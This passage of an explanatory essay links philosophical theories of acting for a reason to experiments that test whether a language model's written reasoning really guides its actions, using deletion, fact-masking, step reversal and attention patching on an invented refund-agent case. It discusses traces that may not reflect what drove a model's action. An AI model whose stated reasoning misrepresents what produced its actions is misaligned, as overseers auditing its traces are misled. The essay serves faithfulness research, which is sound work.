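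Suppose the model took 408 from A and did not use B. If A had been missing and the model had still answered 408 with B in place, B would probably have produced the answer. Swain's account therefore implies that the answer rests on B, which seems wrong as an account of what guided the original run.

Joseph Tolliver raised a further objection to Swain's account. A student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. She also knows how to calculate the length from the period, so her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length if she had not measured it. The account therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the period, even though she derived the period from the length. The same problem could arise if a model worked out 408 and then used it to write "408 ÷ 24 = 17", since 408 can be recovered from that equation.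 A defender of Swain could reply that the student would need an extra inference to get the length from the period, and that we should not allow her one when we imagine the case in which she had not measured the length.

Other accounts correspond more directly to experiments. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional account, in which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or drop the belief when they lose that reason. This is close to a single-step deletion test and has the same weakness. Someone with two sufficient reasons would keep the belief after losing either one, so on a simple reading the belief would rest on neither.

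Kevin McCain's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, avoids this. It requires each reason to be an actual and direct cause of the belief, and the reasons together must be enough to sustain the belief if all its other direct causes were removed. Because the causes must be direct, a belief is based only on the last reasons in a long argument. In the egg problem, the answer of $18 would be based on 9 × $2 but not on the subtraction that gave the 9. McCain can still say that the answer depends on the subtraction.

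On doxastic accounts, whether a belief is based on a reason depends on whether the person regards the reason as a good one. But this is not enough. In one example, a cult leader tells a member, Ezekiel, that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but his other beliefs do not then become based on his belief in God. Similarly, a model's statement that it answered 408 because of step A is weak evidence that it did.

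### Doing one's duty and wanting to

Moral philosophers face the problem when someone has both a duty and a wish to do the same thing. Immanuel Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges honest prices. If he does so only because honesty is good for business, his act has no moral worth. The problem arises if he also cares about honesty and either motive alone would have been enough.

Richard Henson, in *What Kant Might Have Said* (1979), found two standards in Kant for when an action has moral worth. The first is like a battle citation, which a soldier earns by overcoming opposition, and requires duty to prevail without help from inclination. The second is like a fitness report, and requires only that respect for duty was present and would have been enough to produce the action, even if inclination would have been enough too.

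Barbara Herman argued in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981) that the second standard is less clear than it looks. The shopkeeper's sense of duty may keep him honest when nothing opposes it but be too weak when cheating would be profitable. Herman focused on the motive the person actually acts on, which need not be the only one present. She also argued that duty can serve as a limiting condition, where a person acts on an ordinary desire but is ready to stop if the act turns out to be wrong. Duty then resembles the coasting driver, since it controls what the person does without motivating it.

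A test that sets two influences against each other may not show which of them guided an action they both favoured. Even if the shopkeeper's sense of duty loses to greed when the two conflict, he may still have acted from duty when they agreed. Likewise, a written conclusion that fails to override a user's request may still have helped to produce an action that the request also favoured.

### Three accounts and the experiments that fit them

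These examples suggest three ways to understand guidance.

| Account | A deliberation guided an action if | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Actual production | It produced the action by an appropriate route | Tracing the actual run |
| Counterfactual control | A different deliberation would have led to a correspondingly different action, or the deliberation stood ready to correct the action | Replacing the conclusion, or planting an error |
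| Manifested disposition | The action came from the exercise of a tendency to act on such deliberations | Replacing the conclusion to find the tendency, and tracing the run to see whether it operated |

Removing a deliberation helps answer the simplest counterfactual question, whether the action would have happened without it. On all three accounts, an unchanged action isn't evidence that the deliberation didn't guide it, since Jones would have done the same thing without his reasons.

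Davidson's causal account belongs in the first row. It handles Black easily, because Black produced nothing, but to exclude the climber it needs an explanation of what it is to cause an action in "the right way". Frankfurt's account of guidance belongs in the second row. It excludes the climber, who could not control his trembling, but has trouble with breathing and with people who could have intervened but didn't.

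John Turri's account of belief is a version of the third. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turri holds that a person believes something for a reason if the reason's causing the belief manifests the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference. A disposition can exist without manifesting itself. For example, when a fragile glass melts in a furnace, its fragility plays no part in its destruction.

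Applied to actions, this account excludes the cases of Black, the sleeping breather and the climber, whose trembling doesn't manifest a tendency to carry out his plans. It is the strongest candidate for an account of guidance, but it doesn't fully solve Davidson's problem. A tendency to tremble under stress is also a disposition, so we still need to say which dispositions count as acting on a deliberation.

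In an experiment, neither evidence that a model tends to follow its written conclusions nor a trace of a particular run is enough by itself. A model with a strong tendency to follow its conclusions may still have based its action on something else in that run. Tracing might show that a sentence contributed to the action, but it may not show whether the model would have acted differently if it had written a different conclusion.

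### Why a contrary conclusion tests more than a gap

Without his terrible thought, the climber would have kept hold of the rope. The same is true of a murderer who let go on purpose, so removing the thought doesn't distinguish them. Now suppose that each man had pictured the fall just as vividly but concluded that he must hold on. The murderer would have held on, but the climber might well have trembled and let go anyway, because his movement responded to the horror of the thought and not to its conclusion.

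After a reasoning step is deleted, the model's action depends on whatever takes the step's place. Replacing the step with a sentence that has the same position, form and length but a different meaning leaves the model as much room for internal computation as before, so a change in the action is more likely to come from what the sentence means.

Suppose a user asks a model to send a file to an auditor. The model writes, "The client has agreed, so I will send it", and sends the file. Four simple rules would each lead to this action.

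| How the model decides | Conclusion deleted | Conclusion reversed | User's request reversed, conclusion kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its conclusion, or the request if there is no conclusion | Sends | Does not send | Sends |
| Follows only the request | Sends | Sends | Does not send |
| Sends if either favours sending | Sends | Sends | Sends |
| Sends only if both favour sending | Does not send | Does not send | Does not send |

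Deletion gives the same result for the first three rules, although the second ignores the deliberation. Reversing the conclusion distinguishes the first rule from the second, but not the second from the third, under which the conclusion and the request were each sufficient for the action and both contributed to it. To distinguish those two, the experimenter must also reverse the request in a separate trial. A real model may follow a mixture of these rules, in which case the results would be probabilities.

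Reversing the conclusion can also give misleading results. If the trace still contains three good reasons for sending the file, a model that disregards "so I will not send it" may be reasoning well. A model that obeys the sentence may only be following it as a command, which would not show that it is sensitive to reasons. It is therefore better to change a premise too. The experimenter can write that the client has refused, remove everything after that, and let the model draw its own conclusion. If the model concludes that it should not send the file, and does not send it, the action has followed the deliberation from premise to conclusion.

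Even that result describes only the edited run. Kang and colleagues found that altering a number could change which sources the model drew on, so a replacement may reduce the reliance it is meant to measure. In odd cases, an action can also respond to the content of a deliberation without being guided by it. If Black read each of Jones's decisions and moved Jones's body to match, the movements would follow the decisions, but Jones would not be in control of them.

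### Whether a language model can act for a reason

Some philosophers would say that none of this applies to language models. Davidson's reasons consist of beliefs and of attitudes such as wanting, and it is disputed whether a language model has either. Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), warns against using words such as "believes" and "knows" too readily for a system whose basic operation is to predict the next word. Sceptics can add that long experience of slips, reflexes and deliberate acts has taught us roughly what "the right way" means for people, but we have no such experience with transformers.

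Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a reliable way to predict what it does, and some models may qualify by that standard. Frankfurt's idea of guidance is even less demanding, since he applied it to a spider moving its legs as it walks. Davidson did not require people to deliberate before every intentional action, only to have attitudes from which they could have reasoned to it.

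The sceptic can also draw on Frankfurt's account, which separates movements that a creature guides from those that a mechanism inside it guides, such as the widening of a pupil. *Agentially Controlled Action* reports Denis Buehler's proposal for drawing this line in people. He attributes control to the person when it comes from the executive system, which coordinates the other systems in the mind. Whether a language model has anything comparable is an open question, and a model that follows its written conclusions might still be more like a pupil widening than a spider moving its legs.

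The experiments can proceed without settling whether a model's written conclusion counts as its reason for acting. It is a matter of fact whether the action changes when the conclusion changes, and whether the conclusion influenced the action in a given run. A sceptic can accept both findings and still decline to call the conclusion the model's reason. An overseer deciding whether to trust the trace mostly needs the findings. The philosophical question is harder to avoid when someone wants to blame the model for the action, as one might blame a person.

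## Judging one case from start to finish

A company lets its AI support agent refund a purchase if the order is less than 30 days old or the item is defective. A customer asks for a refund on a lamp. The agent's prompt contains an order record from 12 days ago and a warehouse report of a cracked switch, so both conditions hold. The agent writes three reasoning steps and then issues the refund.

- Step 1: the order is 12 days old, so it is within the 30-day limit.
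- Step 2: the warehouse found a cracked switch, so the lamp is defective.
- Step 3: the customer has been patient, so the reply should thank them.

This case and its counts are invented. An experimenter saves the trace, edits it, and has the agent read the edited version and act, 100 times for each edit. The agent can write more reasoning before it acts unless the experimenter blocks this. It must end with one of two commands, refund or refuse. With the trace unedited, it refunds in 98 runs.

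None of the three steps explicitly states the answer, which is the refund. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model reading a finished trace mostly follows any explicit statement of the answer. If step 3 had ended with "and confirm the refund", deleting steps 1 and 2 would have shown little more than the agent's ability to read the answer in step 3.

### Deleting steps while the facts stay visible

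The agent gives a refund in 97 runs without step 1, and in 98 without either step 2 or step 3. Differences this small could easily be chance. Four explanations remain possible for every step: it may have had no effect, another step may serve the same purpose, the agent may write it again, or internal computation may replace it. Removing the courtesy in step 3 has about the same effect as removing either of the steps that give grounds for a refund.

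The agent refunds in 96 runs when steps 1 and 2 are both deleted. If step 2 had been the only substitute for step 1, refunds would have fallen sharply. Step 2 may still be one of several substitutes. The agent may also have looked at the order record and written the date again, which the experimenter can check by reading the new text.

The experimenter then deletes both steps and ends the thinking phase right after step 3, so the agent can't rewrite them. The agent refunds in 95 runs, so it can evidently get from the facts in the prompt to the refund by internal computation, without writing the steps again. It may have reached the original refund this way too, in which case steps 1 and 2 had no effect, or it may have relied on the steps then and used the internal route only after they were deleted.

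### Hiding the facts

The experimenter restores the steps and replaces the order date and the warehouse report with "not available", but leaves the refund rule in the prompt. The agent refunds in 94 runs, so it can act on the written steps when the prompt no longer contains those facts. The steps may still have had no effect in the original run, because a step that did nothing while the facts were visible can become useful once they are hidden.

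With the facts masked, keeping step 1 but not step 2 gives 93 refunds, and the reverse gives 92. Each step is therefore enough without the other. They cite different facts but have the same effect under the company's rule. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, this is an "or" case.

When the facts are masked and both steps are deleted, refunds fall to 11. This rules out an agent that grants every refund regardless of what it reads. The 11 may reflect leniency, or the remark about the patient customer may have led to a few of them. No test so far deletes step 3 together with the others, so we are still assuming, though reasonably, that step 3 has no effect.

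In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a simulated robot that writes out its reasoning before it moves. They changed the object named in the robot's instruction, for example telling it to turn on a box of cream cheese instead of a stove. They then gave it the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction. Its success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points but stayed 38 points below the rate with a correct instruction. The robot's actions clearly depend on the written reasoning, but the false instruction still lowers its success rate. Masking a fact should interfere less, because a missing date doesn't contradict step 1.

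Masking the facts in the prompt also doesn't remove all of their influence, because the agent wrote steps 1 and 2 from the order record and the warehouse report, and those steps still contain the facts. The agent could not have written the steps without the facts, although the 94 refunds show that it can act without rereading them.

### Three histories with the same counts

Let S₁ and S₂ be 1 if steps 1 and 2 are present, and F be 1 if the facts are visible. Apart from a few stray runs, one rule fits every count so far:

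refund = S₁ or S₂ or F.

At least three histories of the original run fit this rule. The agent may have settled on the refund from the prompt alone and written the steps as commentary. It may have acted on the steps, with the direct route from the prompt as an unused backup (preemption). Or it may have used both (overdetermination). We can't tell from the counts which of these happened, because they show only what the prompt and the steps can each do.

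Shapley values don't settle the matter either. With the facts visible, adding step 1 raises refunds per 100 runs from 96 to 98 without step 2 and from 97 to 98 with it, an average increase of 1.5. With the facts masked, adding step 1 raises refunds from 11 to 93 without step 2 and from 92 to 94 with it, an average increase of 42. Step 1 gets 28 times as much credit when the agent can't see the facts, even though its text is the same.

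*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) likewise concludes that the causal importance of a component inside a network depends on what else is available. It is therefore a mistake to treat the larger figure as the step's true contribution, or to assume that the prompt route switched on only after the deletions. Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights show that the second assumption can be wrong for networks.

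### What each explanation predicts

The next table gives the ideal result of each test for step 1. In the "idle" column, the agent originally acted on the prompt alone. In the other columns, step 1 produced the refund, and the agent's only substitute for it is the one named in the column heading. An asterisk marks a refund shared with another column in the same row, and a dagger marks a shared refusal. "Either" means the explanation allows both results, so it can match any other cell. The last two rows cover a further test, in which the experimenter reverses both steps, keeps the facts visible and blocks rewriting.

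| Test | Idle | Duplicated by step 2 | Rewritten | Replaced by internal computation | Refunds in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 deleted | Refund* | Refund* | Refund* | Refund* | 97 |
| Steps 1 and 2 deleted | Refund* | Refuse | Refund* | Refund* | 96 |
| Steps 1 and 2 deleted, rewriting blocked | Refund* | Refuse† | Refuse† | Refund* | 95 |
| Facts masked, both steps kept | Either | Refund* | Refund* | Refund* | 94 |
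| Facts masked, only step 1 kept | Either | Refund* | Refund* | Refund* | 93 |
| Facts masked, only step 2 kept | Either | Refund | Refuse† | Refuse† | 92 |
| Facts masked, both steps deleted | Refuse† | Refuse† | Refuse† | Refuse† | 11 |
| Both steps reversed | Either | Refuse† | Refuse† | Either | 80 |
| Both steps reversed, original attention imposed | Refund | Refuse† | Refuse† | Refuse† | 30 |

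None of the three substitutes explains all the counts by itself. A duplicate in step 2 can't explain the refunds that remain after both steps are removed. Rewriting can't explain the refunds that remain when the experimenter blocks it, and internal computation can't explain why step 2 is enough to produce the refund when the facts are masked. If step 1 produced the refund, it had at least two substitutes, step 2 and the facts in the prompt.

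The predictions in the "idle" column fit the counts in every row except the last. In the first three rows, they are the same as the predictions for internal computation, and in the masked rows that keep at least one step, they allow either result. Running many more deletion tests wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same results on those tests.

### Reversing the steps

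The final test changes the order's age in step 1 to 42 days, which is outside the limit, and changes the warehouse's finding in step 2 to no fault. The prompt still contains the true facts. The agent refuses in 20 runs, compared with 2 originally. Taken alone, that suggests the steps had a modest influence.

The experimenter then repeats the test while imposing the attention patterns recorded when the agent read the unedited trace, much as Kang and colleagues did with written sums. Refusals rise to 70. As in their experiment, the likely explanation is that the agent normally relies on the written steps but turns to the prompt when the two conflict. The imposed patterns make it harder for the agent to turn to the prompt.

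This is the best evidence in this case that the steps weren't idle, because it partly restores the way information flowed in the original run. The prompt may also have had an effect, since the agent still refunds in 30 runs and may have used both the steps and the prompt where they agreed. The experimenter reversed steps 1 and 2 together, so the result doesn't show what each did alone. Reversing one at a time under the original attention patterns would help separate their effects.

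Imposing attention might also cause refusals by garbling the agent's reading. This agent refuses in 89 runs out of 100 when there are no grounds for a refund, so if it loses track of the facts, it may refuse whatever steps 1 and 2 contain. The experimenter can test this with two controls. The first imposes the recorded patterns on the unedited trace, where refunds should stay near 98. The second replaces both steps with neutral sentences of the same length. If refusals again reach 70, the false content isn't what causes them.

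A stronger design uses an edit that implies a result the agent is unlikely to reach by accident. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, using invented facts that a model had to look up in a chain. Each edit implied one particular wrong answer. When they replaced the activations of a written step in Qwen3-4B, the model gave that answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations at a random position. In the refund case, the company's rule could offer store credit for orders between 30 and 60 days old. An agent that issued store credit after reading "42 days" would almost certainly have used the number.

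In the refund case, editing the text gives a lower score than intervening inside the network, but Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found the opposite. Editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of their cases, more than replacing activations did, and they recommend treating scores from text edits as upper bounds. Their activation score may be somewhat low, because they replaced one layer at a time and the model could still read the original step from earlier layers. No fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other.

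*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that imposing attention patterns from clean text on corrupted text made results worse in three of four models, because the model attended to the right positions but picked up the wrong words there. The refund test relies on roughly the same effect, so its 70 refusals measure the harm false steps can do when the agent has to read them. True steps in the same positions may have added little to what the agent already had from the prompt.

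Attention patterns can also carry part of a decision. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), copying only the patterns of certain attention heads into an otherwise unchanged run reproduced a substantial part of an earlier intervention's effect. Here the patterns come from runs that nearly always ended in refunds, so any decision they carried would favour a refund and make 70 an underestimate.

The wording of the false steps also matters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that edits that inject confidence carried an error forward in 36.8% of cases. "Clearly outside the limit" might produce more refusals than "outside the limit", so the experimenter should choose the wording before seeing any results. Reversing the steps is also a better test than deleting them of whether they guide the answer, because a refusal would then match the reversed steps.

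### How much an unchanged result rules out

Suppose the experimenter had run the agent only 10 times without step 1 and it had refunded every time. If deleting the step changes the action with probability p, the chance of seeing no change in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If removing the step leaves the action unchanged in all 10 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often the step decides the action is about 26%. Ten unchanged actions are therefore compatible with a step that decides the action in a quarter of runs. With 100 unchanged runs, the limit falls to about 3%. At 99% confidence, the limits are about 37% for 10 runs and 4.5% for 100.

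Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial has suffered a given side effect. For trials with more than 30 patients, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives 3/n as an approximate upper limit on the side effect's rate, where n is the number of patients. It adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for the side effect. This advice also applies to reasoning traces, since an experimenter who records only the final command could miss a refund for the wrong amount.

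The formula assumes independent runs. One hundred runs of the lamp case are much less informative about refunds in general than about the lamp case itself. Zhai and colleagues resampled whole problems when computing their confidence intervals, because traces of the same problem resemble one another. They found no critical steps among 698 on GSM8K. If those steps were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.4%. But the steps came from roughly 58 traces, and the corresponding upper limit on the share of traces containing a critical step is about 5%.

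### Stating the smallest effect that matters

The original agent doesn't always refund, so the experimenter has to compare refund rates with and without step 1. Deleting the step lowers refunds from 98 to 97. A significance test would find no significant difference, but that isn't evidence that the step had no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends first choosing the smallest effect of interest, then testing whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. To rule it out, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie wholly within those limits.

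For the fall from 98 to 97, that interval runs from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 5.5. If the company cares about changes of 10 points or more, the experimenter can report that deleting step 1 has no effect of that size, but if it cares about changes of 5 points, the same data are inconclusive. Nobody can judge the claim "step 1 makes no difference" without knowing which limit the experimenter used, and an experimenter who sets the limit after seeing the results can pick one that the results meet.

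The limit should come from a practical decision. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, where researchers set the limit at 9 millimetres because that is about where patients begin to feel slightly better. For the support agent, the company might ask how many wrongly explained refunds would make it stop relying on the traces in its audits.

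Excluding a smaller difference takes many more runs. If the true refund rate is 98% with and without the step, the experimenter needs roughly 130 runs of each version for an 80% chance of excluding a 5-point difference, and roughly 840 for the same chance of excluding a 2-point difference.

An average can also hide effects that matter. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced the words of suspect steps with words of equal length from other problems. Overall accuracy changed by −0.002 (p = 0.78), which the paper calls essentially a null. But on PrOntoQA, one of its problem sets, where the steps depend tightly on one another, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. An experimenter should therefore state the smallest effect of interest for each kind of case as well as for the average.

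### Choosing which steps to delete together

The refund trace has only two steps worth pairing, but a trace of 20 steps has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. At 100 runs each, testing the pairs would take 19,000 runs, and testing the subsets would take more than 100 million. Testing all 190 pairs at the usual 5% level would also produce nine or ten false positives on average, even if no pair had any effect.

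The experimenter can avoid most of this by grouping steps by the work they appear to do, before running anything. Suppose that in a 20-step refund trace, three steps mention the date, four mention the defect and two announce the refund. Four deletions are then worth making:

- the three date steps
- the four defect steps
- all seven of those
- all nine, including the announcements

Each deletion needs to be tested with the facts visible and with them masked. It also needs a control that deletes the same number of steps at random from the other 11, in case any large cut disturbs the agent. That makes 16 conditions and 1,600 runs in total.

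Grouping by content can miss a substitute that no reader would recognise, such as a vague remark from which the agent can still infer the date. A greedy search may find it, but the search picks whichever set happened to do best, so the experimenter should confirm the result on fresh traces.

Before running the key condition of their robot experiment, Trinh and colleagues named one test as decisive and chose the task as the unit of analysis, which gave them 10 observations instead of 600. Success rose on all 10 tasks, which would happen by chance once in 1,024 times if rises and falls were equally likely. They had also predicted in writing that the restored reasoning would leave the robot 5 to 15 points short of its normal success rate. The actual gap was 38 points, so they had badly underestimated how much the false instruction would still matter.
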